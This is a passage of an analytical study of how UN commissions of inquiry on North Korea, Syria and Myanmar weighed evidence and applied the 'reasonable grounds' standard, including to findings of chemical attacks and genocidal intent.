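There is a serious argument for counting a state's refusal of access as evidence against it. If North Korea had no political prisoners in the valleys the commission had identified, it could have shown this by letting investigators visit. A government that can disprove a grave accusation so easily has a strong reason to do it, so its refusal seems to suggest that the accusation is true.

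How much a refusal of access supports an allegation depends on how the same government would behave if it were innocent. North Korea had not admitted the UN's special rapporteur since the post began in 2004, and in 2009 it accepted none of the 167 recommendations that other states made in a routine review of its human rights record. It later turned down meetings with a group of experts who reported to the UN Human Rights Council in 2017, and ignored their request to visit. Suppose that such a government would refuse access 99% of the time if an allegation were true and 95% if it were false. A refusal would then raise the probability that the allegation is true from 50% to only about 51%.

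The UN Commission of Inquiry mostly avoided treating North Korea's silence as proof, because it considered that silence only after asking whether the evidence met the reasonable grounds standard. It then wrote that it could draw conclusions and inferences "more comfortably" because North Korea had declined so many chances to respond. On the best reading of this passage, the refusal made it fairer to rely on the procedure but did not add to the evidence. A state that ignores an invitation to correct the findings has little ground to complain that it wasn't consulted. But the word "inferences" leaves some doubt, since a commission that feels more comfortable drawing an inference may also need less evidence for it.

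The commission used secrecy as evidence in one place. Former officials had described oral orders, numbered copies of sensitive documents that staff had to hand back, and the systematic destruction of incriminating papers. The commission concluded that these precautions indicated knowledge and approval at the centre of government. This inference is stronger than one from an unanswered letter because it rests on testimony about what officials did to hide particular information. But it is still limited, since a secretive state may protect all its documents this way, including harmless ones.

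Refusing access can also work in a government's favour. North Korea's refusal left the commission without recent witnesses, reliable prisoner numbers and the archives it needed to decide whether genocide had occurred.

### The 2025 review

Ten years after the commission reported, the Human Rights Council asked OHCHR for a follow-up report. OHCHR (2025) covered developments since 2014 and assessed how far North Korea had carried out the commission's recommendations. OHCHR staff interviewed 314 people who had left the country, according to Global Issues' *DPR Korea* (2025), and consulted organisations and experts.

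OHCHR found that the situation had not improved and had in many respects worsened. Human Rights Watch (2025) highlighted OHCHR's findings of increased surveillance, forced labour and severe punishment, which matched much of its own research. OHCHR also found that North Korean law allowed the death penalty more widely than a decade earlier and that the authorities used it more. These findings support the commission's judgment that the system behind the abuses would persist, but OHCHR's task was to provide an update rather than re-examine each of the 2014 findings.

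The review relied on the same kind of witness as the commission, but recent witnesses were harder to find. Two human rights organisations noted in a joint statement to the Council (FIDH, *North Korea*, 2025) that North Korea had sealed its borders and criminalised communication. Fewer people could therefore leave and describe the latest conditions. OHCHR could compare the capital punishment laws in force in 2014 and 2025, but it could not count the executions.

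## Syria, 2011 to 2026: findings built up and cross-checked over time

The Human Rights Council created its commission of inquiry on Syria in August 2011, five months into an uprising that President Bashar al-Assad's government was trying to crush, and has renewed its mandate ever since. The commission has been able to revisit its earlier findings, whereas the Gaza mission ended once it had reported and nobody could revise its findings. Other international bodies have also investigated some of the same attacks in Syria.

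Until December 2024 the commission worked from outside the country, as the North Korea commission had. Its chair, Paulo Sérgio Pinheiro, went to Damascus for talks in June 2012, but Assad's government never let his investigators work in Syria. After a coalition of armed groups overthrew Assad, the commission could enter the prisons it had been describing for 13 years.

### One standard under two names

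The commission's first report, in November 2011, called its standard of proof "reasonable suspicion". The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria's *Report of the independent international commission of inquiry* (2012), dated 22 February, states that the commission was applying the standard from its first report, but calls it "reasonable grounds to believe". It defines the standard in the familiar way, as a reliable body of evidence consistent with other information. In practice, this usually meant at least two consistent and reliable witness accounts.

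The definition has hardly changed since. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry* (2026) uses the same words and repeats the 2011 reminder that the commission is not a tribunal. The change in name from "suspicion" to "believe" therefore did not raise the threshold, although "believe" sounds firmer. The commission did gather more evidence, with its total interviews rising from 369 by February 2012 to 1,062 by that July.

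The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria's *Report of the independent international commission of inquiry* (2012) of August, which has the same title as the February report, again named reasonable grounds to believe as its standard. But an annex used the older phrase for Al-Qubeir, a village near Hama where dozens of people died on 6 June. The commissioners found only "a reasonable suspicion" that pro-government forces had unlawfully killed civilians or captured fighters there. The weaker phrase suited the evidence, since they had testimony from one eyewitness, a defector, and some of the dead may have been taking part in the fighting. In the main text, however, the commissioners listed Al-Qubeir among the places that showed the army's pattern of unlawful killing, and concluded that the cases in the report met the higher-sounding standard. Anyone who read only the main text would not have known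 that this case was less certain than the others.

The commission counted only deaths that its own interviewees had described first-hand, which gave 840 for the five months to July 2012. The government's total since the start of the unrest was 7,928, and opposition groups and other organisations counted between 17,000 and 22,000. The commission could not confirm any of these larger figures, and its own was a minimum rather than an estimate.

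The commission also had uneven access to witnesses. Most victims of the armed opposition remained in Syria, where investigators could not meet them. Of about 300 interviews on unlawful killings, 285 concerned government forces and their militia, and 15 concerned the opposition. The commission concluded that the government's violations were far worse than the opposition's in gravity, frequency and scale. That was very probably right, given the army's tanks, artillery and helicopters, but the interviews alone could not have shown how large the difference was.

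### Houla: from three suspects to one

Al-Houla is a group of towns north-west of Homs. On 25 May 2012 soldiers and insurgents fought in one of them, Taldou, and about 100 people, possibly more, died. Army shelling killed some. Gunmen shot dead many others, mostly women and children, at close range in their homes. They went to seven houses of the Abdulrazzak family, on Saad Road at the edge of the town, and to two houses of the Al-Sayed family on the main street, opposite a hospital that the army had occupied for months. Activists and many survivors blamed the army and the Shabbiha, a pro-government militia. The government blamed 600 to 800 "terrorists", who it said had punished families for refusing to join the revolt.

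A month later, the UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria's *Oral Update of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry* (2012) listed three possible culprits: the Shabbiha or another local militia, perhaps helped by the army; anti-government fighters; and foreign groups of unknown affiliation. The commissioners thought anti-government fighters unlikely but could not rule out any of the three. By August they had interviewed eight more witnesses, including six from the Taldou area, two of whom were survivors, and had studied more satellite images and videos.

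| Question | June 2012 | August 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the checkpoint near the Al-Sayed houses? | Unclear whether soldiers were manning it at the time | The government, throughout the day |
| Could insurgents have reached the Abdulrazzak houses? | Yes, through fields or in small numbers | Not in a group of any size |
| Which side did the families support? | Undetermined | Surviving relatives fled to opposition areas |
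| Who was responsible? | Forces loyal to the government "may have been" | Reasonable grounds to believe it was government forces and Shabbiha |

The new evidence was strongest for the Al-Sayed houses, which stood 75 to 100 metres from the checkpoint. The commission had established that the front line ran north of that position, so for the government's version to be true, insurgents would have had to cross the line, shoot a family beside an army post and leave unhindered.

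The commission reasoned that killing more than 60 people at the Abdulrazzak houses had probably taken a large group, and that soldiers at a position 1.3 kilometres away, with a clear view of the town, would have noticed such a group arriving. Witnesses described cars, minivans and pickups with mounted machine guns. The argument is good but depends partly on those witnesses, because a few men on foot would have been much harder to see. Opposition activists reached the houses that same day to collect the bodies, although soldiers apparently shot at them.

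The survivors' behaviour also counted against the government's account. The dead included a retired colonel of the security forces and his son, who was still serving. Their surviving relatives fled to opposition territory instead of seeking help from the soldiers nearby. They were unlikely to have done so if insurgents had shot their family, although the two men's service had at first suggested an insurgent attack on a loyal family.

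In almost all of the more than 40 interviews the commission considered, interviewees blamed government forces and Shabbiha. The commissioners thought it very unlikely that dozens of people had kept up a lie for weeks. The greater danger was that neighbours who hated the government had come to share an honest but mistaken belief. The physical evidence about access was valuable because it did not come from them alone.

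The government's case depended on two witnesses. German and Russian journalists had published the same version of events, but the commission found that they had relied mainly on the same two people. One witness said that the killers had shot the Al-Sayed family from across the street, whereas UN observers who visited the house saw signs of shots at close range. The commission asked on 13 July to question both witnesses. Syrian diplomats offered on 3 August to arrange this, but the interviews had not taken place by the report's deadline. The commission rejected their testimony without interviewing them, but it gave reasons that readers could check.

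The wording of the August finding varies within the report. In the summary, the commission "found" government forces and Shabbiha responsible. In the main text, it said it had reasonable grounds to believe this, and in the annex it wrote only that the killers were "aligned to the Government". That September, the UN Human Rights Council's resolution *Situation of human rights in the Syrian Arab Republic* adopted the firmest wording and condemned the massacre on the basis of the commission's attribution.

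In June the commission already thought the insurgents were unlikely to be responsible for the Houla killings, yet it made no finding against the government. It seems to have wanted more proof than the definition of its standard requires, at least for an accusation this grave.

### A commissioner's remark about sarin

Carla Del Ponte, a former chief prosecutor of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, joined the commission in 2012. In an interview with Swiss television on 5 May 2013, she said there were strong, concrete suspicions, but not yet incontrovertible proof, that the nerve agent sarin had been used in Syria. She added that the rebels had used it, not the government. Her evidence came from investigators' interviews with victims and doctors in neighbouring countries, and from how doctors had treated the patients.

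The commission corrected her the next day, stating that it had reached no conclusive findings on whether any party had used chemical weapons. Even if she was right to suspect sarin, treatment records are poor evidence of who released a poison, though they can help identify it.

In June 2013 the commission reported reasonable grounds to believe that limited quantities of toxic chemicals had been used in four attacks that spring. It could not determine which chemicals were used, how they were delivered or who had used them. By February 2014 it had concluded that whoever attacked the Damascus suburb of Ghouta with sarin in August 2013 probably had access to the Syrian army's stockpile. The chemicals used five months earlier at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, had the same hallmarks. This made it less plausible that rebels had made the weapons, but the commission wrote that the evidence about the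 perpetrators had not met its threshold in any of the incidents.

Del Ponte had qualified her remark about the unfinished investigation, but many news organisations reported that a UN investigator had accused the rebels. A commission decides its findings collectively so that colleagues can challenge a member's hunch before it reaches the public.

### Khan Shaykhun: when agreement counts as confirmation

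On the morning of 4 April 2017, sarin killed at least 83 people in Khan Shaykhun, an opposition-held town in north-western Syria. Three international bodies investigated:

- The commission of inquiry interviewed 43 witnesses, victims, rescuers and medical workers, and studied satellite images and photographs of weapon remnants. It reported in September 2017.
- A fact-finding mission from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the treaty banning them, reported in June. Its task was to establish whether somebody had used a chemical weapon, not to identify the user.
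- The Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the Security Council had set up with staff from the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible, reported in October.

None of the three visited the town.

| Question | Commission of inquiry | OPCW mission | Joint mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it sarin? | Yes | Sarin or a sarin-like substance | Yes |
| Did an aircraft drop it? | Yes, a Syrian Su-22 | Outside its task | Probably, judging by the crater and the casualties |
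| Was the Syrian government responsible? | Reasonable grounds to believe so | Outside its task | "Confident" that it was |

The three findings that the chemical was sarin were not independent, because the commission had no laboratory of its own and the mechanism built on the OPCW mission's work. If the OPCW's samples had been contaminated or planted, all three bodies could have been wrong. The variety of the samples made the conclusion secure. OPCW staff attended autopsies of victims in a neighbouring country, and the Syrian government handed over material that it said came from the site. Laboratories found sarin in samples from both sides of the conflict.

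The agreement about responsibility was more informative, because the commission and the mechanism used different evidence. The commission relied on witnesses and reports from aircraft spotters to identify the plane as a Su-22, a type that only Syrian forces flew there. The mechanism found that impurities in the sarin matched OPCW samples of a chemical from Syria's declared stockpile, taken before the chemical was destroyed. A mistake in identifying the aircraft would not have affected the impurities found in the soil. Neither line of evidence was enough alone, since insurgents could in principle have stolen sarin from the army, and an aircraft sighting does not show what the aircraft dropped.

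The investigators relied on many of the same residents, hospitals and rescue workers, most of them hostile to the government. The mechanism also found hospital records listing at least 57 patients as admitted before the attack. It did not establish whether this came from poor record-keeping in the chaos or an attempt to stage evidence, but it judged that the problem did not outweigh the rest of the evidence. Syria rejected the conclusion, and its ally Russia argued that bombs might have hit a rebel chemical store. The commission had considered that explanation and thought it extremely unlikely.

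Two investigations, like two witnesses, confirm each other only if the same error could not have affected both. Investigators from different bodies may still rely on the same laboratory result or the same local organisation's list of the dead.

In 2020 a new OPCW team with the power to identify perpetrators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian Su-22s had dropped sarin bombs on nearby Ltamenah twice in the two weeks before the Khan Shaykhun attack. This supports the earlier conclusion, since it shows the air force using the same weapon in the same area, but it does not directly prove who struck Khan Shaykhun.

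### ISIS and the Yazidis

In June 2016 the commission concluded that the Islamic State (ISIS), a jihadist group that then held large parts of Syria and Iraq, had committed genocide against the Yazidis and was still doing so. The Yazidis are a religious minority who live mostly in northern Iraq. ISIS had attacked their home region of Sinjar in August 2014, killed men and older boys who refused to convert, and taken thousands of women and children captive. The attack took place in Iraq, outside the commission's mandate, but ISIS had moved many of the captives to Syria and sold women and girls there as slaves.

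The commission based the report on documents, ISIS's own publications and 45 interviews with survivors, religious leaders, smugglers, medical workers and others. It found that ISIS had committed all five acts listed in the Genocide Convention: killing, causing serious bodily or mental harm, imposing deadly living conditions, preventing births and transferring children out of the group. It counted separating men from women as one of the measures to prevent births, and training captured boys to fight for ISIS as one form of transferring children.

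Intent, which the Darfur commission had found missing and the North Korea commission had left open, was much easier to establish here because ISIS published its reasons. Its magazine described the Yazidis as pagans whose continued existence Muslims should question, and set out religious rules for enslaving Yazidi women. ISIS treated captured Christians differently because its doctrine allowed them to live under its rule if they paid a tax. The commission could therefore compare ISIS's public statements with its conduct, instead of inferring intent from the conduct alone.

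Personal motives do not exclude an intent to destroy a people. ISIS fighters who kept Yazidi women alive to rape or sell them may have wanted pleasure and money, but they could still be carrying out a plan to end the women's community, and ISIS had organised the sales and justified them by the women's religion. The commission used the same standard of proof as in its other reports, but this evidence appears to have exceeded it comfortably. In 2021 a court in Frankfurt convicted an ISIS member of genocide against the Yazidis, on evidence that met the criminal standard.

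### Inside the prisons

The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria was finishing *Web of Agony* (2025), a long report on Assad's prisons, when he fell on 8 December 2024. The report covers detention from 2011 to 2020 and draws on interviews with more than 2,000 people, including over 550 survivors of torture. Former officials explained how the security agencies worked, and survivors, relatives and doctors described what happened inside. The report is a useful record of what the commission believed before it could see the prisons for itself.

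The Commission's first team arrived within weeks and visited sites including Sednaya, the most notorious military prison, and a military intelligence branch in Damascus, according to UN Geneva's *Syria* (2024). Some evidence was already gone. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry* (2025) notes that in some places people might have deliberately removed or burned it. By the investigators' second visit, in January, the new authorities had secured many sites. Commissioner Hanny Megally told journalists that the country was still "rich in evidence" (L'Orient Today).

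The opening of the prisons tested the commission's earlier findings. Thousands of detainees came out, some after decades, but the fate of more than 100,000 people remained unclear. If the former government had still been holding most of the disappeared, they should have come out too. The commission also visited several mass graves and heard about others. This evidence fits its earlier conclusion that the government had killed detainees on a scale that amounted to extermination, a crime against humanity. In March 2026 the commission repeated that the former government's detention practices had been crimes against humanity.

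This confirmation has limits, because an empty cell does not show who died in it, and a mass grave may hold soldiers or bombing victims as well as prisoners. Registers, transfer orders and forensic work could correct the commission's account of particular deaths and make its estimate of the number of disappeared people more precise. Access did not produce such corrections quickly, because somebody has to find, preserve and read the archives. The commission has also spent much of its time inside Syria on new violence rather than on older cases such as Houla, where investigators could now examine the sites and question former soldiers.

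In the second half of 2025, a UN budget crisis left the commission with about half of its approved staff and forced it to cut back its travel to Syria, which had finally admitted it.

### Violence under the new authorities

Ahmed al-Sharaa, whose group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham had led the offensive, headed the new government. His government gave the commission what UN News (2025) described as full access, and the commission then had to investigate that government.

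Its first major case was the violence of March 2025 on the coast and in western central Syria, home to many Alawis, the minority to which the Assad family belongs. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria reported in *Violations against civilians in the coastal and western-central regions* that the immediate trigger was an arrest operation by the interim authorities on 6 March. Fighters loyal to Assad attacked government forces. Members of those forces and private individuals then killed people in their homes and in collective executions. The commission put the death toll at over 1,400, mostly Alawi civilians, and found no evidence of a government policy to carry out the attacks.

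Syria's foreign minister replied that the report aligned with the government's own findings (The Star's *War crimes likely committed in Syria's coastal massacres, UN commission says* (2025)). Governments seldom confess to crimes they did not commit, so an admission by the accused side is usually strong evidence. It is strongest on what the government had least reason to admit, that its own men had killed civilians. Its agreement that no policy lay behind the killings adds little, because it had every reason to say so. A year later, 14 suspects had gone on trial, but the responsibility of senior commanders was still unclear.

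In July 2025, fighting between Druze and Bedouin communities in the southern governorate of Suwayda drew in government forces and tribal fighters. The New Arab's *UN says 1,700 killed during violence in Syria's Suweida* reports that the commission counted at least 1,707 dead, mostly Druze civilians, and that a separate Syrian government inquiry counted 1,760. The similar totals are reassuring about the scale of the deaths, but it is less clear how independent they are. The government's inquiry had not been able to enter Druze-controlled areas by the time the commission wrote its March 2026 report, and may have had to rely on lists compiled by others.

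The commission found that government forces, Druze armed groups and tribal fighters had all committed war crimes in Suwayda. It left open whether some of the acts were also crimes against humanity, pending further investigation. UN News (2026) used "may amount to" for both classifications, which was weaker than the commission's wording on war crimes in its main 2026 report.

In that report, the UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria also documented torture in 18 official detention facilities and 12 makeshift ones between January and October 2025. Some methods were the same as under Assad, including suspending prisoners by the wrists and beating the soles of their feet. The commission documented 11 deaths in detention and tracked another 23. The government confirmed 21 deaths in three central prisons and attributed them to natural causes.

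Because the state holds both the prisoner and the records, human rights law presumes that it is responsible for a death in custody unless it shows otherwise through a proper investigation. The commission applied this presumption to these deaths and concluded that the government had violated the right to life in the cases where the government had not shown otherwise. Such a conclusion can rest on the state's failure to explain the death, even if investigators lacked reasonable grounds to believe that a guard killed the prisoner.

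The commission and the government disagreed most sharply about abducted women. The commission investigated the abductions of 21 women and girls, most of them Alawi, and found that at least eight had suffered sexual violence. The interior ministry looked into 42 alleged abductions and confirmed one. It explained the others as short absences, elopements, flight from domestic violence or false claims on social media. The two sets of cases may overlap only partly, so both accounts could be partly true. The commission also found that officials had discouraged families from pursuing cases, sometimes with threats, and that in two cases the authorities had arrested women for morality offences after freeing them. A woman who knows this has good reason to tell the police she left home voluntarily, which makes the ministry's figure less reliable than the commission's interviews.

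The commission's investigations continue. JURIST's *UN Syria inquiry urges investigation and accountability for detainees* (2026) reports that after a visit in July 2026, two commissioners called for fair trials and answers about the missing, and saw little improvement in detainees' rights. In September they told the Human Rights Council that there had been too few trials. UN News' *Syria’s transition hinges on justice for all, UN Human Rights Council hears* (2026) adds that the commission was examining reported killings of detainees during fighting that January between government forces and the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces, and that it believed violations by Israeli forces on Syrian territory might amount to war crimes.

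## Myanmar, 2018: inferring genocidal intent on reasonable grounds

ISIS's intent toward the Yazidis was fairly easy to establish because the group published its reasons for attacking them. Myanmar's army published no plan for the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine, so a UN fact-finding mission had to infer the purpose of the army's 2017 operations from what soldiers did, what commanders said and how the state had treated the Rohingya for decades. The mission concluded in 2018 that senior officers should be prosecuted so that a court could decide whether they were guilty of genocide. Whether the evidence justified that conclusion depends on how many other explanations a fact-finder has to rule out.

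### 875 interviews and no access

The Human Rights Council created the mission in March 2017. Its chair was Marzuki Darusman, who had served on the North Korea commission, and its other members were Radhika Coomaraswamy of Sri Lanka and Christopher Sidoti of Australia. Five months later, on 25 August, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), a small armed group, attacked a military base and up to 30 security posts and killed 12 members of the security forces. The army responded with what the authorities called "clearance operations". Within about a year, some 725,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh.

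Myanmar gave no official reply to the mission's draft findings, its list of questions or its three letters asking for access. It told the Human Rights Council that the mission would not help national reconciliation, according to UN Geneva (2018).

The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2018) describes the mission's methods. The mission interviewed 875 victims and eyewitnesses, more than 600 of them about the events that began in August 2017. Investigators made unannounced visits to different parts of the refugee camps and gave priority to the newest arrivals. Where possible, they chose people who had not yet spoken to a journalist or another organisation.

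The mission argued that entering Myanmar would not necessarily have produced better information, because witnesses there feared reprisals. This is plausible for villagers but not for soldiers. The mission heard from some former officials but could not interview any serving soldiers or officials, and officers' testimony and written orders would have been the most direct evidence of the operations' purpose.

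The UN Human Rights Council's shorter *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) cites satellite images showing that fires partly or wholly destroyed at least 392 villages, 40 per cent of all settlements in northern Rakhine. About 80 per cent of the burning took place in the first three weeks. The fires often spared villages of ethnic Rakhine, the state's Buddhist majority, that stood next to burned Rohingya ones, a pattern that accidental or random fires would not have produced.

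### Min Gyi

The mission reconstructed events in six villages or areas in detail. One was Min Gyi, which the Rohingya call Tula Toli. About 4,300 Rohingya and 400 ethnic Rakhine lived there, on land with a river on three sides. The village chairman, an ethnic Rakhine, had told the Rohingya that soldiers would come but would not harm them.

Survivors said soldiers entered from the north on the morning of 30 August 2017, shooting and setting fire to houses. Many villagers ran to a sandbank, where they were trapped between the soldiers and the water. Soldiers shot some of those who tried to swim across, and others drowned. On the shore the soldiers separated the men from the women and children, killed the men and burned the bodies in pits. They also killed children. They took women and girls in small groups to houses, raped them, and then locked the houses and set them on fire. The few women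 who survived had burns and stab wounds consistent with their accounts.

The mission was surer of some parts of this account than others. Satellite images confirmed that about 440 structures had burned by 16 September and that the ethnic Rakhine village to the south was intact. Rohingya volunteers in the camps compiled a list of at least 750 dead, but the mission could not verify the whole list. All the mission's interviewees identified soldiers as the main perpetrators, and several recognised the shoulder patch of the army's Western Command. The mission wrote only that it "believes" the helmeted men in camouflage came from the 99th Light Infantry Division, although other credible sources also placed that division in the village.

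The mission's evidence confirmed a massacre of up to 100 Hindus at Kha Maung Seik but did not show who was responsible.

### What the mission concluded about genocide

In its shorter report to the UN Human Rights Council, the mission stated without qualification that crimes against humanity "have been committed". It was more guarded on genocide, finding "sufficient information to warrant the investigation and prosecution of senior officials" in the army's chain of command, "so that a competent court can determine their liability for genocide". In its detailed findings, it concluded on reasonable grounds that "the factors allowing the inference of genocidal intent are present".

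Neither sentence states that genocide took place. The mission explained that nobody can make a finding of genocide in the abstract, because the crime requires a particular person or group to have intended the destruction. It had asked whether the circumstances from which international tribunals inferred genocidal intent in other cases were also present in Rakhine, and had not concluded that any particular individual had this intent.

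The mission nonetheless publicly named six officers, including the commander-in-chief, Senior General Min Aung Hlaing, and the commanders of the 33rd and 99th Light Infantry Divisions. OHCHR keeps the full list of suspects confidential. The mission chose the six because of the forces they controlled, so there was little risk of the mistaken identity that can occur when a witness recognises a face. But their rank shows only that control, and the evidence of their intent was much weaker.

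### From prohibited acts to intent

The argument in the detailed findings has four steps:

1. The Rohingya are a group that the Genocide Convention protects.
2. The security forces committed four of the five acts that the Convention lists: killing, causing serious bodily or mental harm, imposing conditions of life calculated to destroy the group, and imposing measures intended to prevent births.
3. Five sets of circumstances pointed to an intent to destroy the group.
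4. The other explanations for the violence were not reasonable.

The evidence for killing and serious harm was very strong. The other two acts are harder to prove because purpose is part of their definition. Food shortages, for instance, count only if they were calculated to destroy the group. As evidence of measures to prevent births, the mission cited official limits on marriage and on the number and spacing of Rohingya children. It also cited the rapes, which it said "may have been aimed at" the victims' capacity to have children. In the shorter report, it dropped this "may" and wrote that the army's conduct amounted to all four acts.

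For the third step, the mission adopted the tribunals' definition of destruction. The perpetrators must intend to destroy the group, or a substantial part of it, physically or biologically. Intending to drive it out or erase its culture is not enough. The most important question about each indicator is therefore whether it points to destruction rather than expulsion. The last column of the table gives an answer for each indicator, though the mission itself did not set out its reasoning this way.

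| Indicator | Examples | Would it also fit a campaign of expulsion? |
|---|---|---|
| Oppression and hate speech | Officials and monks called the Rohingya illegal immigrants and a threat to the nation | Yes |
| Statements by commanders and soldiers | The commander-in-chief wrote of an "unfinished job"; soldiers shouted "we will kill you all" | The first would, the second much less |
| A discriminatory plan | The state restricted Rohingya births and settled other groups on Rohingya land | Mostly |
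| Organised destruction | The army flew in troops beforehand and used the same methods across three townships | Yes |
| Extreme brutality | Soldiers killed infants and people who were trying to flee | Partly |

The evidence that the operations were organised was among the mission's best. In the weeks before the ARSA attacks, the army moved two divisions into Rakhine. Over the preceding months, security forces had removed the fences around Rohingya homes and confiscated knives, while the authorities armed some ethnic Rakhine. When the operations began, witnesses from distant villages described the same sequence of events. This evidence makes it very unlikely that a few undisciplined units acted on their own, but it doesn't show what the planners were trying to achieve.

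The mission recognised part of this problem. It wrote that wanting to change an area's ethnic composition is not conclusive evidence of genocidal intent, and that people can force a group to leave without meaning to destroy it. It argued that the indicators had to be considered together, which is sound because several weak indicators can add up to a strong case. But if every indicator fits expulsion just as well as destruction, adding more of them does not help to decide between the two.

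### Why not counter-terrorism or expulsion?

The mission considered three other explanations for the violence, including the government's claim that the army had been fighting terrorists. The mission replied that the army knew ARSA was small and could have fought it with far more limited means. Soldiers who burn whole villages, rape women and kill babies are not looking for insurgents. This rebuttal is convincing, although a real insurgency may have helped to trigger the operations. Myanmar still defended the operations as counter-terrorism in January 2026, at the International Court of Justice hearings in The Gambia's genocide case against it, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026).

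The mission also considered whether the authorities only wanted to change the population balance in Rakhine. It answered that they had pursued this aim for years by discriminatory but non-violent means, and that the aim did not require mass killing and rape.

Expulsion is the hardest explanation to exclude, and the mission gave it only one paragraph. The mission argued that the scale and brutality of the violence, the demolition of the villages and the decades of persecution made it "difficult to consider any such inferences as reasonable". But armies have often used massacres and rape to make the rest of a population flee, and most of the Rohingya in northern Rakhine did flee. Some of the mission's evidence also fits expulsion well. Soldiers shouted "go away" and "you don't belong here" during attacks, and the army laid mines near the border, apparently to stop refugees from returning.

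The best evidence that the army wanted more than expulsion is that soldiers killed people who were already leaving. At Min Gyi, soldiers shot villagers who were swimming away and killed others who were surrounded on the shore. The mission also found that soldiers had killed Rohingya on the road and at border crossings. An army that only wanted people gone would have had little reason to kill them. The mission could have made more use of this evidence, although it is better evidence of what the soldiers and officers on the spot intended than of what the generals intended.

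The mission proposed to approach intent "in reverse", by asking what the authorities would have done if they had wanted to destroy the Rohingya. It found that their actions read like a checklist for destruction. For a fair test, the mission also needed to ask what the authorities would have done if they had only wanted to drive the Rohingya out. Much of the checklist would have been the same: hateful propaganda, planning, killing, terror and burned homes.

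The evidence about the commander-in-chief's purpose came largely from his public statements. In a Facebook post on 2 September 2017, he called the "Bengali problem" an "unfinished job" that earlier governments had failed to solve. (People who consider the Rohingya foreigners usually call them "Bengali".) In its detailed findings, the mission treated the fact that he linked the operations to this old problem as a sign that they were not a response to ARSA. In its shorter report, it wrote that he had *stated* that they were not a response to a concrete threat from ARSA, but the post as the mission quotes it contains no such statement. "Solving" the problem is ominous, but it could mean expulsion as easily as killing.

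The shorter report also rejects the alternatives more firmly, calling them "unreasonable," while the longer report calls them difficult to consider reasonable. The Goldstone mission had likewise worded its summary more strongly than its detailed chapters.

The difficulty arises partly because the mission did not keep to its narrow definition of destruction. It described the demolition of villages as the "physical destruction of Rohingya life as it once was", although a community can lose its villages while its members survive. It also found that soldiers had used sexual violence partly to weaken the Rohingya's social cohesion and help break down their way of life. Deen-Racsmány, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal “Intent to Destroy”*, shows that both sides in the court case drew on such passages. The Gambia cited the finding on sexual violence, while Myanmar pointed to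 the mission's wording when stressing the difference between physical and cultural genocide.

Deen-Racsmány argues that the Convention's text does not require an intent to destroy a group physically, and that the International Court of Justice should reconsider its view that it does. If she is right, the argument that the army committed genocide becomes much stronger, because evidence that it wanted to end Rohingya life in Rakhine permanently would help show genocidal intent. However, both parties before the Court accepted the narrower definition, as did the mission when it set out the law.

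### From the generals to the state

The mission's final report, the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2019), turned to Myanmar's responsibility as a state. The mission concluded on reasonable grounds that the evidence of the state's genocidal intent had grown stronger since 2018. It also concluded that there was a serious risk of further genocidal acts, and that Myanmar was failing in its duties to prevent genocide, investigate it and criminalize it under effective domestic laws. The mission then handed its evidence to a new investigative mechanism for Myanmar.

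Finding a continuing risk required less proof of past intent than a conviction would. Many Rohingya were still in Rakhine, the state still denied them citizenship, and the laws and army command were largely unchanged. Even someone unsure about the generals' aims in 2017 could therefore reasonably fear more violence.

The mission's 2019 finding about the state's intent is harder to reconcile with its caution in 2018, when it declined to find genocide in the abstract because intent belongs to particular people. A state can be legally responsible for genocide without a prior criminal conviction, but someone acting for it must still have had the intent. Attributing intent to "the state" can obscure who had it, just as the Goldstone mission's references to "the Israeli forces" obscured what the officer who ordered the al-Samouni strike knew.

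### A reasonable conclusion or the only one

Suppose a careful fact-finder studies all this evidence and thinks it 45 per cent likely that the generals wanted to destroy the Rohingya, 45 per cent likely that they wanted only to expel them and 10 per cent likely that they were only fighting insurgents. Intent to destroy is then a reasonable conclusion, but so is intent to expel. The fact-finder may accuse the generals of genocide if intent to destroy need only be a reasonable conclusion, but not if it must be the only reasonable one.

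The judges of the International Criminal Court disagreed about this when they considered the first warrant for Omar al-Bashir. The prosecutor had no direct evidence that Sudan's president wanted to destroy the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa peoples of Darfur, and relied entirely on inference. The majority of the pre-trial judges, who applied the stricter test, found that other motives could reasonably explain the crimes, and that official statements showed an intent to persecute these groups rather than destroy them.

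Judge Anita Ušacka dissented, arguing that the prosecutor needed to show only that genocidal intent was a reasonable inference, and had done so. The Myanmar mission later cited her opinion for its list of factors relevant to intent.

In the International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2010), the appeals judges unanimously rejected the majority's test. They reasoned that a prosecutor would have to disprove every other reasonable conclusion to meet the test, which would remove all reasonable doubt. They also cited a European human rights ruling on arrests, under which an objective observer must be satisfied that the person "may have committed" the offence.

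The appeals judges sent the matter back to the pre-trial judges to decide whether the evidence against al-Bashir met the lower test. In a second decision that July, the pre-trial judges found that it did and issued a new arrest warrant (International Criminal Court, 2010).

The "only reasonable conclusion" test follows from the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. It applies whenever prosecutors have to prove an element of any crime by inference, not only genocide. If a court tried the officer who ordered the al-Samouni strike for deliberately attacking civilians, it would have to decide whether the evidence left any reasonable possibility that he did not know they were there. The test for inferences is lower when the standard of proof is lower.

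In the example, the generals could therefore be arrested for genocide, but a trial court would have to acquit them of it unless further evidence ruled out expulsion as their aim. The 45 per cent is invented, since the appeals judges gave no figures, but it illustrates that there can be reasonable grounds to believe genocidal intent existed without that intent being more likely than not.

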